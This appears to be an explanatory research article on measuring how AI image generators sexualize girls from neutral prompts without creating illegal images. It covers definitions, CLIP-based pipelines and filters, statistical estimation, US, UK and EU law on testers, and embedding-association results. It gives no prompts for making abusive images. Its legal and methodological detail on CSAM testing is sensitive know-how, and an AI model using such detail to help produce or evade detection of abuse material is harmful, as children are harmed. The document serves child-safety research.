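# Measuring how image generators sexualize children without making illegal images

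## The quantity to be measured and why it is hard to observe

An image generator is a model that makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Researchers have studied the social biases of these models for several years, mostly by checking whom a generator draws when the prompt names a job. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers and found 32 that dealt with gender, 23 of which also covered occupations. It lists only two papers under sexual and explicit content, one about people who are not cisgender and one about harmful prompts that a generator amplifies when it draws women. As the survey describes them, neither concerns children.

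Some generators, however, make sexualized pictures of girls when the prompt mentions nothing sexual. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* that two generators did this far more often for girls than for boys. Checking such a result directly would mean generating many pictures of children and counting the sexualized ones. Because making those pictures may be a crime, researchers usually measure a related quantity and infer the one they want to know. Whether the inference is sound depends on exactly what they want to know, so they need to define it carefully.

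### Sexualization and sexual objectification

The usual starting point for defining sexualization is the American Psychological Association's *Report of the APA Task Force on the Sexualization of Girls* (2007). It says sexualization occurs when any one of four conditions is met. A person's value comes only from sexual appeal or behavior; a standard equates being attractive, narrowly defined, with being sexy; others treat a person as a thing for their sexual use and disregard her capacity to act and decide for herself; or someone inappropriately imposes sexuality on a person. The third condition is sexual objectification, which much of the report's evidence concerns. The task force thought the fourth was especially relevant to children because they have seldom chosen the adult sexuality imposed on them. The definition excludes young people's self-motivated sexual exploration and age-appropriate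 information about sexuality.

None of the task force's examples depends on nudity. One is a five-year-old walking through a mall in a short T-shirt with the word "Flirt" on it. Another is an advertisement that blurs the line between women and girls by posing adult models sexually in pigtails and ruffles. A program that looks for bare skin would not flag the T-shirt.

The literature on sexual objectification largely goes back to *Objectification Theory*. In it, Fredrickson and Roberts (1997) argued that girls and women in a culture that objectifies the female body learn to view themselves as an observer would, and that habitually monitoring their bodies brings shame and anxiety. Their definition, quoted in *My Physical Appearance at the Center of Others' Concerns* (Chevallereau, Stinglhamber and colleagues, 2021), describes the experience of being treated as a body, or a set of body parts,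 valued mainly for its use to others. A synthetic child has no experiences, so to apply the definition to generated pictures, a researcher has to restate it in terms of what a picture shows.

Researchers have not settled how sexualization and sexual objectification relate. Calogero (2012), in *Objectification Theory, Self-Objectification, and Body Image*, defines sexual objectification as reducing a person to a body for sexual use. *Gender and Media Representations*, a literature review, notes that authors often class it as one type of sexualization, which fits the task force's scheme. But Ward, Daniels and colleagues, in *The sources and consequences of sexual objectification*, conclude that the field has no shared understanding of the difference. Some researchers define sexualization by how much others value a person for sexual appeal, and others by visible features such as the level of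 undress. The same photograph of a woman in a bikini may count as "sexualized" in one experiment and "objectified" in another.

The measured rate depends considerably on the definition. In one analysis that Ward and colleagues cite, 54% of the pictures of women under a fitness hashtag showed at least one aspect of objectification, such as a sultry gaze, and almost 26% of these objectifying pictures involved sexy posing. Counting only posing would therefore lower the rate to about 14% of all the pictures of women.

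A workable definition for generated images is that sexualizing a person means depicting her as sexually available, or chiefly as a body for others' sexual interest. Under this definition, sexual content depicting adults does not always sexualize them, a distinction *Gender and Media Representations* stresses, but sexual content depicting children almost always does. The girl in a generated image does not exist and chose nothing, so any adult sexuality in the image is imposed on her, which meets the task force's fourth condition.

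### From prompt to picture

A typical generator has three parts. An encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. An image-making network turns the embedding and some random numbers into a picture. A safety filter, if the operator has installed one, checks the prompt, the picture or both, and blocks what it flags.

The best-known encoder is CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining. It is really a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. Both produce lists of the same length, so that a text t and an image v can be compared by the angle between them:

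cos(t, v) = (t · v) / (|t| |v|)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Training takes a batch of pictures and captions, raises the similarity between each picture and its own caption, and lowers it between that picture and every other caption. After enough batches, a description and a picture that fits it lie close together.

The encoder learns what "girl" means from whatever regularly accompanies the word in captions and pictures on the web, and some of that is pornographic. Wolfe and colleagues point to an audit of LAION-400M, an open collection of similar size, that found pornographic images and misogynistic text. They also suggest that models trained on paired images and text may be especially likely to learn this bias, because media that show women in sexual settings also tend to describe them as bodies. The picture and the caption then carry the same bias, and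 the model learns to associate them.

Generators use CLIP in different ways. Stable Diffusion, an open-source generator, uses only CLIP's text encoder. VQGAN-CLIP, also open-source, makes a picture, measures its similarity to the prompt and adjusts the picture to raise the score. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 turns a point in CLIP's shared space into an image. These systems date from 2022 or earlier. A newer generator may use a different encoder, so a finding about CLIP may not apply to it.

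In a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, the image-making network starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, using the embedding to steer the result towards the prompt. The same prompt gives a different picture when the starting noise is different, so a single example, whether shocking or innocent, is weak evidence about the generator.

Filters also complicate the measurement. The developers of DALL-E 2 added a text filter to stop users from deliberately producing sexualized images of minors. Such a filter would not block a prompt that names only a girl's age unless it blocked every mention of children. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a Safety Checker module that labels images as safe or unsafe. When a filter screens the output, the generator has two rates of sexualization, one before filtering that describes the network and one after filtering that describes what users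 receive.

An outside researcher often cannot tell which of these they are observing. Wolfe and colleagues excluded DALL-E from their experiments because its developers had applied undisclosed bias mitigations. They also excluded GLIDE, another OpenAI model, because filtering had removed its ability to draw people.

### The target as a probability

Since the output varies from one picture to the next, the quantity of interest is a probability. For a given generator and a girl of age a,

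p(girl, a) = P(the image is sexualized | a neutral prompt naming a girl of age a)

where a neutral prompt names a person's age, sex or race and nothing sexual. The condition after the bar matters more than it may seem. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), human raters scored generated pictures of people for sexual content, and the scores shifted with the wording of the prompt. Pictures of women from neutral prompts received significantly lower scores, while negatively worded prompts raised the scores for women and men alike. A researcher who pooled all these prompts would get an average that describes no particular kind of request. The result is also a useful check on expectations: a neutral prompt does not sexualize women in every generator, and whether it sexualizes girls is something to measure for each model.

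If the law were no obstacle, estimating p would be simple. Researchers would generate n pictures, have people judge them, and divide the number judged sexualized by n. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true rate of 10% and 100 pictures, that is 3 percentage points, so the estimate would usually fall between 4% and 16%. Generating 1,000 pictures would narrow the range to about 2 points either way, but would produce roughly 100 sexualized pictures of children. Even if a generator produced no sexualized pictures in 100 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

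Researchers measure bias by comparing such probabilities. Bias between the sexes can be measured as the difference p(girl, a) − p(boy, a) or as the ratio of the two, and the choice matters. Suppose the rates are 10% for girls and 5% for boys, and a filter then blocks four fifths of the sexualized pictures in both groups. If a blocked picture counts as not sexualized, the rates fall to 2% and 1%. The difference shrinks from five percentage points to one, but the ratio is still two. Neither measure reflects how high the rates are. A generator that sexualized both girls and boys 30% of the time would be much worse than the one in this example, yet it would show no bias between the sexes.

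Tracking p(girl, a) as a rises shows how sexualization changes with age. The definition again causes trouble, because the American Psychological Association task force held that what is inappropriate for a six-year-old might be perfectly appropriate for a girl in high school. Judges who adjust their standard to the child's age will produce a different curve from judges who apply one standard to all ages. Researchers must also choose between the age given in the prompt and the age the person appears to be, since the person in the picture may look older or younger than requested. A generator that answers a request for a young teenager with a sexualized grown woman has failed in a different way from one that sexualizes a child.

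For race, the comparison holds sex and age fixed and subtracts the rate for White girls from the rate for another group, such as Black girls. The task force gives a reason to make this comparison, which is that girls and women of color have long faced stereotypes that focus on their sexuality and bodies. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) studies adultification, meaning the treatment of Black girls as older than White girls of the same age. It makes the same subtraction, but with average ratings of perceived age and revealing clothing instead of probabilities of sexualization.

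Comparing two rates takes more pictures than estimating one. With 100 pictures of girls and 100 of boys, a true difference between 10% and 5% is only about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Covering ten ages, two sexes and two races, with 1,000 pictures for each combination, would take 40,000 pictures.

### Default behaviour and capability

All of this concerns a generator's default behavior, meaning how often it produces sexualized images when the prompt is neutral and asks for nothing sexual. Capability, by contrast, is the highest rate a determined user could reach with any request or modification available to them.

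Capability therefore can never be lower than the default. A high default rate shows that the generator can produce sexualized pictures of girls, but a low rate doesn't show that it can't, since a generator may produce none from neutral prompts and still comply with a deliberate request. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* touches on both the default and capability. It measures racial gaps in the output and raises the possibility that some generators make it easier to produce sexualized material of minors, though the racial gap alone would not establish that.

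A model's capability to sexualize children and its tendency to do so by default affect different people and need different remedies. Capability matters mainly because some users intend abuse, and text filters such as DALL-E 2's are aimed at those users. A sexualized default affects people such as a teacher who wants a picture for a worksheet or a girl who types in her own age, and a prompt filter does little to help them.

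### Replacing one part at a time

The direct experiment on default behaviour has four parts: a generator, a prompt about a child, an image and a human judge. Indirect designs replace one of these parts or use existing pictures instead of generating new ones. Each replacement adds an assumption.

| Design | What it replaces | With what | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association test | The generator | Its encoder | A bias in the embeddings carries over into the pictures |
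| Unseen scoring | The human judge | A classifier's labels | The classifier labels children's pictures as a careful person would |
| Clothing ratings | The sexual content | How revealing the clothes are in non-sexual pictures | More revealing clothes go with more sexualization |
| Stand-ins | The sexual content | Drawings or a lawful substitute concept | The generator handles the substitute as it would the real subject |
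| Adult prompts | The child | An adult | The pattern among adults continues below 18 |
| Existing images | The act of generating | Pictures that others have already made | Those pictures resemble what neutral prompts yield |

The replacements do not all produce the same kind of result. In unseen scoring, a program labels the pictures and no person looks at them. This still gives a rate, so one can ask how far the program's errors have moved it from p. An association test measures how close two groups' embeddings are to sexual and non-sexual descriptions, and no formula converts that into the share of pictures that a user would find sexualized.

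A comparison between two rates can sometimes be correct even when the rates themselves are wrong. If a classifier misses half of the sexualized pictures of girls and half of those of boys, both measured rates will be half their true value, but the ratio between them will be right. If it flags a bare shoulder on a girl but not on a boy, it will show a bias even when the generator has none. So a researcher who wants only the comparison doesn't need an accurate substitute, provided that its errors affect both groups equally. Assuming equal errors is weaker than assuming accuracy, but it still needs evidence.

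Researchers also combine replacements within one study. Wolfe and colleagues ran association tests on CLIP and scored generated pictures with a classifier. The manual check they report for the classifier used pictures generated for age 18, so it supports the labels for younger ages only if the classifier makes the same kinds of mistake with pictures of younger girls.

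## What the law forbids a tester to generate

For the main offences, a prosecutor has to prove that a picture shows "sexually explicit conduct", or is obscene or indecent, and that the defendant knew enough about it. These tests are narrower than sexualization, so some sexualized pictures of children are lawful while others are serious crimes. A tester who sends a neutral prompt can't know in advance which kind will come back. The illegal kind is called child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that has largely replaced the "child pornography" of older statutes.

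### Realistic images

US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2252A) prohibits knowingly receiving, distributing or possessing child pornography, which section 2256(8) defines in three ways. Pfefferkorn applies each definition to generated images in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024). The first covers images whose production involved a real minor in sexually explicit conduct, and she reads it to include the output of a model trained on photographs of abuse. The second covers computer-made images "indistinguishable" from a photograph of a minor in such conduct. The third covers images altered to show an identifiable child. A neutral prompt is unlikely to produce such an image because the prompt names nobody.

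The ban on indistinguishable images may be unconstitutional. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on images that merely appeared to show minors, because making them harms no actual child. In 2003 Congress replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from". Pfefferkorn sees little difference between the two phrases. She concluded in 2024 that a wholly synthetic image remains protected speech unless it is obscene, though no court had yet ruled on the new wording. Section 2252A(c) of the statute also offers a defence to a defendant who proves that no actual minor was used to make the image.

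If Pfefferkorn is right, whether a generated picture is protected speech or child pornography could depend on the model's training data. An outside tester seldom knows what a model was trained on, and so may have trouble proving which applies. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on open problems in preventing AI-generated CSAM, note that investigators have found CSAM in datasets used to train popular models. *Position* states flatly that intentionally generating CSAM is illegal in the United States. A laboratory would be prudent to assume so, but the constitutional question is less settled than that statement suggests.

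The law of England and Wales is stricter. Section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to make an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of anyone under 18. A pseudo-photograph is an image that "appears to be a photograph", and the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet confirms that this includes images made by AI. The child need not exist. In *R v Bowden* (1999) the Court of Appeal held that downloading a picture counts as making one because it creates a new file, and by that reasoning generating one does too.

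A person charged with possessing or showing such an image can plead a legitimate reason, but a person charged with making one can't. The closest defence for the maker is that it was necessary for preventing, detecting or investigating crime. A police contractor might rely on that. A university team measuring what a generator does with innocent requests would find it harder, because the users who make those requests are committing no crime.

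### Images that nobody looks at

Scoring the pictures without viewing them spares staff from seeing them, but it leaves open the legal questions of whether an image exists and what the tester knew about it.

A generated file legally counts as an image even if nobody opens it. Section 2256(5) defines "visual depiction" to include stored data that can be converted into a visual image, and the 1978 Act has a similar rule for photographs. Kale and colleagues recommend research on audits that stop before a diffusion model has finished removing the noise. It is unclear how the law would classify the half-finished data, since software could often complete the picture.

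The leading English authority on knowledge is *R v Smith; R v Jayson* (2002), two appeals that the Court of Appeal heard together. The court held that making an indecent image of a child requires a deliberate act, done with knowledge that the image is, or is likely to be, such an image. Jayson had viewed web pages, and the court held that calling up an indecent image on a screen was enough, even if he did not intend to keep it. Smith's case concerned email attachments, and a person who opens one without knowing what it probably contains commits no offence. A tester with no reason to expect indecent output would therefore have an answer to the charge.

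A published study could defeat a tester's claim not to have known that indecent images were likely. In *R v Harrison* (2007), the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction over images that appeared in automatic pop-up windows, because the defendant knew that the sites he visited were likely to produce them. By the same reasoning, a researcher who has read that a generator often makes indecent pictures of girls, and then runs it on the same prompts, may know that more are likely. The study would need to show how often the pictures were indecent in law, though. Wolfe and colleagues reported how often a classifier labelled pictures sexual, and many such pictures would not meet that legal test. A finding about one model is also weak evidence about another. A researcher trying to replicate a result exactly is therefore in the weakest legal position, even though exact replication is normally good scientific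 practice.

The size of the experiment also matters. If 1% of a generator's pictures of girls are indecent, any single picture is unlikely to be, but the chance that a batch of 500 contains at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. *Smith and Jayson* did not concern bulk generation, and its test of "likely" could apply to each picture, in which case the tester may be innocent, or to the whole batch, in which case the tester is almost certainly guilty.

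American law requires knowledge, which is harder to prove than an awareness of likelihood, but it treats wilful blindness as knowledge. The Supreme Court described wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. A prosecutor could describe scoring images with a classifier, without anyone looking at them, in much the same terms. The tester could reply that the classifier is there to find out what the pictures contain, and that nobody looks because looking does harm. But if the classifier shows what the pictures contain, its labels are also evidence that whoever keeps the flagged files knows what they are.

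In England, the offence of making the images is complete once the image exists and the maker has the required knowledge, so deleting the files afterwards doesn't undo it. Deletion can end possession, however. In *R v Porter* (2006) the Court of Appeal held that a person who has deleted images and can no longer retrieve them does not normally possess them. Prompt deletion therefore limits how long a tester possesses the images and may influence a prosecutor's decision whether to bring a case.

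Section 2252A(d) of the federal statute provides a defence to possession for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly, in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to law enforcement and gave it access. The person must also have let nobody else see or copy them. This defence suits someone who finds one or two images by accident. It would not cover an experiment with 1,000 prompts if even 1% of them produced illegal images, because that would be about ten images.

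### Clothed children

Most sexualized output probably shows clothed children, and here the two legal systems differ further. The federal definition of sexually explicit conduct includes the "lascivious" (roughly, lustful) exhibition of the genitals or pubic area. In *United States v. Knox* (1994), a federal appeals court held that this could cover girls in leotards, underwear and bikinis because the camera had lingered on their covered genital areas. Many courts assess such pictures using six factors from *United States v. Dost* (1986), which include the picture's focus, the pose, the clothing and whether the image seems meant to arouse the viewer. In *United States v. Hillie* (2022), the appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected that approach and required that the display in the picture itself suggest sexual desire or activity.

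Congress wrote a narrower definition for computer-made images that merely look real. The exhibition must be "graphic", meaning that a viewer can see part of the genitals or pubic area, or else "simulated". How *Knox* applies to a synthetic girl in a swimsuit is therefore uncertain. A revealing outfit or flirtatious pose alone would usually fall outside the federal statute, even though human raters might reasonably call the picture sexualized.

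England's indecency test is wider. Juries apply recognised standards of propriety and need not find nudity or a sexual act. In *R v Graham-Kerr* (1988) the Court of Appeal held that the photographer's motive does not affect whether a photograph is indecent, so a researcher's good purpose would not make a picture decent. The same court held in *R v Owen* (1988) that the child's age can count, so a pose acceptable for an adult may be indecent for a girl of 14. A team with servers in both countries could therefore commit a crime in England by generating a picture that is lawful in the United States.

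Researchers who rate age and clothing try to avoid the problem by requesting only non-sexual pictures. Their legal risk comes from the occasional sexual picture the generator produces anyway, and it grows once earlier work or their own pilot run shows that such pictures appear regularly.

### Drawings

A tester who generates cartoons can still break American law. The "indistinguishable" definition excludes drawings, but Section 1466A prohibits producing, receiving, distributing or possessing an obscene picture of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, in any medium. It expressly applies even if the minor does not exist. Under the test in *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

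Juries have to judge each picture on those terms, and appeals courts sometimes disagree with their verdicts. Pfefferkorn describes *United States v. Arthur* (2022), in which the Fifth Circuit reversed a conviction over a simple drawing of a girl because it did not find the drawing patently offensive. Prosecutors had also rarely used the statute. Her search in December 2023 found 138 federal cases citing it, compared with 7,475 citing section 2252A. The test applies to the work itself, so a picture does not obviously gain scientific value from being made for research, though a tester might argue that it does.

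Federal prosecutors in Wisconsin applied the statute to generative AI in *United States v. Anderegg*. In 2024 they charged Steven Anderegg with using Stable Diffusion to produce obscene images of minors, and with distributing and possessing such images. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession count under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects having obscene material in one's own home, but let the production and distribution counts stand. The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, where the case was pending in 2025. Even if Anderegg wins the appeal outright, the ruling would do little to protect a tester, because generating an image is production and images stored on a university server are not kept in a home.

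England and Wales have a separate offence for images that do not look like photographs. Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 prohibits possessing a "prohibited image" of a child. The image must be pornographic and grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and it must either focus on the genitals or anal region or portray one of several listed sexual acts. A cartoon girl in a suggestive pose would usually not meet that definition, although a photorealistic version might well be indecent. Having a legitimate reason is a defence to possessing a prohibited image, but not to making an indecent image under the 1978 Act.

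### Designs that generate no children

A researcher who prompts only for adults can still get an image of someone who looks like a child. Under the 1978 Act, an image counts as showing a child if that is the main impression it gives, whatever the prompt said. The American test for indistinguishable images also depends on what an ordinary viewer would conclude. This risk is greatest with prompts for people aged 18 or 19, the adult ages closest to those researchers want to learn about.

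In England, downloading pictures that other people have generated also counts as making them, and in the United States the collector risks a charge of receipt or possession. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), which concerned a university lecturer, an English court accepted that genuine research could be a legitimate reason for possession but told judges to be sceptical of the claim. It suggested asking whether the researcher had any alternative to holding the material.

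An association test on an encoder generates no images. If the test uses photographs of children, the tester's legal exposure depends on where the photographs came from and what they show.

### The United Kingdom's new offence and testing power

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing", which can be a program or an online service, for creating child sexual abuse images. Possessing or supplying such a thing is also a crime. The maximum sentence is five years. A defendant is not liable if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the thing was, or that they acted to prevent or investigate crime. Parallel provisions cover Scotland and Northern Ireland, although the Scottish one leaves out prohibited images that do not look like photographs.

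According to the government's factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. An ordinary generator that sometimes sexualizes girls was not made for that purpose, so keeping a copy should not be an offence under this section. That reasoning would not cover a researcher who downloads an optimised model to study it. Section 75 widens the offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to include guidance on creating these images. A detailed log of prompts that reliably produce illegal pictures might come close to being such guidance, whatever the researcher's reason for keeping it.

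Neither provision was in force when the official text was last updated, in late August 2026. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), published in October, describes the ban on adapting models as existing law, but this may mean only that Parliament had passed the ban.

Sections 111 and 112 matter more to testers. The government proposed them in November 2025 to allow testing of models for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as CSAM, according to Hanson's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). Later that month, Hanson presented them to the House of Lords as a defence for authorised persons, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences, including making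 and possessing indecent images, possessing prohibited images, and the new generator offence. The regulations may set conditions and fees, and may make breaching the conditions a crime punishable with a fine.

The two sections have been in force since 29 June 2026, but a tester has no defence until the Secretary of State has made regulations and authorised that tester under them. The Act does not name any authorised testers. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds and removes CSAM online. Section 111 does not exclude universities. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, the amendment would let testers assess models before release, though some campaigners thought it did not go far enough.

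It is also unclear how well the power fits the study of default behaviour. Section 111 covers testing whether a technology "may be used to create" prohibited material, and one illegal picture is enough to show that capability. Estimating how often neutral prompts lead to such pictures requires hundreds more, and the Secretary of State could reasonably authorise the first kind of test and refuse the second.

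### The European Union

Directive 2011/93 sets the EU's baseline by requiring member states to criminalise producing realistic images of a child engaged in sexually explicit conduct. It applies to conduct "without right", and its recitals allow a national defence for scientific or similar purposes. States may also exempt wholly synthetic material that someone makes and keeps solely for their own private use, provided there is no risk of dissemination. A research group sharing files among its members would have difficulty qualifying for that exemption. Since both exceptions are optional, a tester has to check the law of each country involved.

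The European Commission proposed a revised directive in February 2024, partly to deal with AI-generated material. The Internet Watch Foundation was still pressing for EU action in October 2026, in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026).

### The case for an American safe harbour

As of September 2025, US federal law did not protect testers (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Arkansas had included an exception for adversarial testing in its law on possessing CSAM, but the exception didn't bind federal prosecutors, who could still charge a tester there under sections 2252A and 1466A.

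Pfefferkorn has argued for a narrow federal safe harbour that would let companies test their models without fear of prosecution. According to Mithani, she reasons that offenders try everything while the people checking the safeguards work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Legal uncertainty also deters work that may well be lawful. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, told Mithani that his team would do more testing itself if it knew which parts were legally risky.

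Congress could protect testers by statute, which Pfefferkorn prefers. The Department of Justice could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute them, much as it did in 2022 for good-faith security research under the computer fraud statute. A letter or an executive order would be quicker than a statute, but a later administration could withdraw either. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would not be practical for large numbers of companies.

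One objection to giving testers immunity is that offenders could pose as safety staff. Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That would make impostors easier to exclude, but it would also exclude independent academics, who are the most likely to publish an unflattering rate. She has also heard a political objection in Congress, that protecting testers would help large technology companies that deserve punishment. This is a weak argument against testing, since the children whom a model sexualizes gain nothing when its developer is afraid to test it.

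### What the limits do to audits and testing

In July 2026 Kale and colleagues still listed law enforcement as the only group in the United States able to generate CSAM legally. Their summary of who may do what, which takes a mainly American view, comes to this:

| | See CSAM | Use hashes | Train on CSAM | Generate CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | No |
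| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A hash is a digital fingerprint that identifies a known file without displaying it. To check whether a training set contains CSAM, an auditor would start by comparing its hashes with a list of hashes of known CSAM, but academics outside the permitted groups don't have that list. Matching also misses uncatalogued material. Classifiers can look for new images, but no standard public test set exists for measuring their errors, because possessing one would be illegal. As a result, researchers can't directly establish whether removing, say, 99.9% of the CSAM from a dataset is enough to stop a model from learning to make it.

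The law also limits testing of the finished model. Kale and colleagues found that developers report either testing substitute concepts or avoiding the subject. Their own experiment used blond hair and eyeglasses to test whether a model can combine things it has only seen separately. Current methods for recovering training images from a model rely on prompting for them, which would be a crime in the case of CSAM. Even searching for models that offenders have trained on abuse images may expose a researcher to legal risk.

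Testers who can't legally handle this material usually work with partners who can, which is slow. Rust-Smith's team at Thorn has to wait for authorised partners to report how its detection models perform, whereas an engineer would ordinarily look at the errors and adjust the model. Hotlines such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children can give outsiders limited, secure access to real material, but hotlines may not generate any, so they can't test an image generator directly either. Police forces have the legal authority, but Kale and colleagues point out that they may lack the money and technical skill.

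They ask policymakers to create secure, limited routes for vetted institutions to test models for this capability. They also consider the objection that child safety needs only more consistent use of existing methods. They answer that those methods assume access to data and freedom to generate, both of which the law rules out. That answer is convincing for dataset audits and direct tests of capability. It is less convincing for a developer's own tests with neutral prompts about children, where much of the output is lawful and the developer could at least record how often its filters intervene.

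## Association tests on image-text encoders

An embedding-association test measures how close an encoder's embeddings of photographs and phrases, or of phrases alone, are to one another. Wolfe and colleagues ran such tests on nine CLIP-type models and found patterns that resemble sexual objectification. These results don't directly show how often a generator sexualizes girls, because every person in the photographs was an adult and the tests measured encoders rather than generated pictures.

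### How the test works

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the test in 2017 for single words, and other researchers adapted it to sentences and then to images. It uses four sets. The target sets, X and Y, represent the groups that the tester wants to compare, such as photographs of women and photographs of men. The attribute sets, A and B, hold two kinds of description, such as sexual phrases and the names of professions. For each target w, the tester computes its average cosine similarity to each attribute set and subtracts:

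s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive association score means that w lies closer to the phrases in A. The effect size then compares the two groups:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose three photographs of women score 0.03, 0.05 and 0.04, and three of men score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.00. The means are 0.04 and 0.01, so the gap is 0.03. The standard deviation of all six scores is about 0.019, which makes the effect size, d, about 1.6, twice the usual threshold for a large effect. The gap is small, given that each cosine can range from −1 to 1, but d is large because every photograph of a woman scores higher than every photograph of a man.

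The statistic d measures how consistently two groups differ, not how often something happens, so a d of 1.6 does not imply a high rate of sexualized pictures. Multiplying all six scores by ten would leave d unchanged. Subtracting 0.1 from each would also leave it unchanged, although every photograph would then lie closer to the professions than to the sexual phrases.

The usual labels for small, medium and large effects also fit this test only loosely. Cohen's d normally divides the difference between the group means by the spread within each group, which would give 3.0 in the example. The association test divides by the spread of both groups together, which includes the gap between them, so d can't exceed 2 when the groups are the same size. If the scores are roughly normal, a d of 1.2 means a random member of X outscores a random member of Y about 86% of the time.

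To get a p-value, the tester regroups the same photographs and finds the share of groupings that give a difference at least as large as the original. The difference is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum in Y, or 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09 in the example. Six photographs can form two groups of three in 20 ways, and only the original grouping gives a difference as large as 0.09, so p is 1/20, or 0.05. With 20 photographs in each group there are about 138 billion groupings, so testers usually sample a few thousand at random. A low p-value means that random groupings of these particular photographs would rarely produce so large a difference. The test doesn't measure whether the photographs and phrases represent what the tester had in mind.

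### The experiments on adults

Wolfe and colleagues tested eight of OpenAI's CLIP models, all trained on the same data, and one OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M. Their emotion experiment builds on a psychology finding that people attribute fewer emotions and thoughts to women they objectify. If an encoder has learned the same bias, it should match phrases that mention an emotion more closely to photographs of clothed women than to those of partly clothed women.

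The tests used the Sexual Objectification and Emotion Database, which holds 28 standardized photographs of each of ten white women. The women are shown from the waist up, in either a black shirt or a black bra, with neutral, angry, sad and happy expressions. In the test for anger, X was 20 photographs of angry expressions with the women in shirts, and Y was 20 with the same women in bras. Set A held six phrases such as "angry person", and set B held the same phrases without the emotion. Each phrase was placed in five sentence templates, giving 30 prompts per set. A positive d means that the emotion phrases fitted the women in shirts better.

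In a second experiment, Wolfe and colleagues compared women and men at work, using 20 photographs of each sex from Google image searches for scientists, doctors and chief executives. They excluded sexually suggestive photographs. Set A described someone as a sexual partner and set B named related professions, so a positive d means that the women's photographs were more strongly associated with the sexual phrases, relative to the professions, than the men's were. The table gives the results for both experiments, using the stronger of two intensities for each emotion. An asterisk marks p below 0.05.

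| Model | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Science | Medicine | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.09* | 0.95* | 0.22 | 0.60* | 0.37 | 1.03* |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 1.26* | 0.51* | 0.68* | 0.11 | 0.79* | 0.76* |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.26 | 0.33 | −1.08* | −0.07 | 1.11* | 0.68* |
| CLIP RN50 | 0.70* | 0.44 | −0.24 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 1.20* |
| CLIP RN101 | 1.11* | 0.96* | −0.29 | 0.65* | 0.99* | 1.20* |
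| CLIP RN50x4 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.88* | 1.13* |
| CLIP RN50x16 | 1.26* | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 1.02* | 0.80* |
| CLIP RN50x64 | 1.06* | 0.63* | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.66* | 0.32 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.37* | 1.61* | 1.26* | 0.62* | 0.86* | 0.89* |

The anger result is fairly consistent, with significant effects in seven of the nine models. Sadness has significant effects in five. Happiness does not fit the pattern. Most models show almost no effect, and in ViT-L/14 the phrases about happiness fitted the partly clothed women better. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that smiling is so common in web photographs that the models treat it as the default, and that "happy" may reflect the pleasure of an imagined viewer. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the result, and the experiment doesn't test either.

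Two smaller experiments tested how the women's clothing affects the models. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influence a model's score, covered only the face when the women wore shirts, but the face and chest when they wore bras. The researchers also captioned the photographs with Antarctic Captions, a program that uses CLIP. Words for the woman's emotion appeared less than half as often when she was partly clothed, and words for anger appeared less than once in 1,000 captions.

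These results support the claim that partial undress interferes with how CLIP matches women's faces to emotions, but they are weaker evidence that the cause is sexual. A bra gives CLIP something besides the face to match with a caption, and a large hat might have had the same effect. Photographs of women in conspicuous but unrevealing clothes would have been a useful control. Photographs of partly clothed men would also have helped, but Wolfe and colleagues point out that no equivalent database of men exists.

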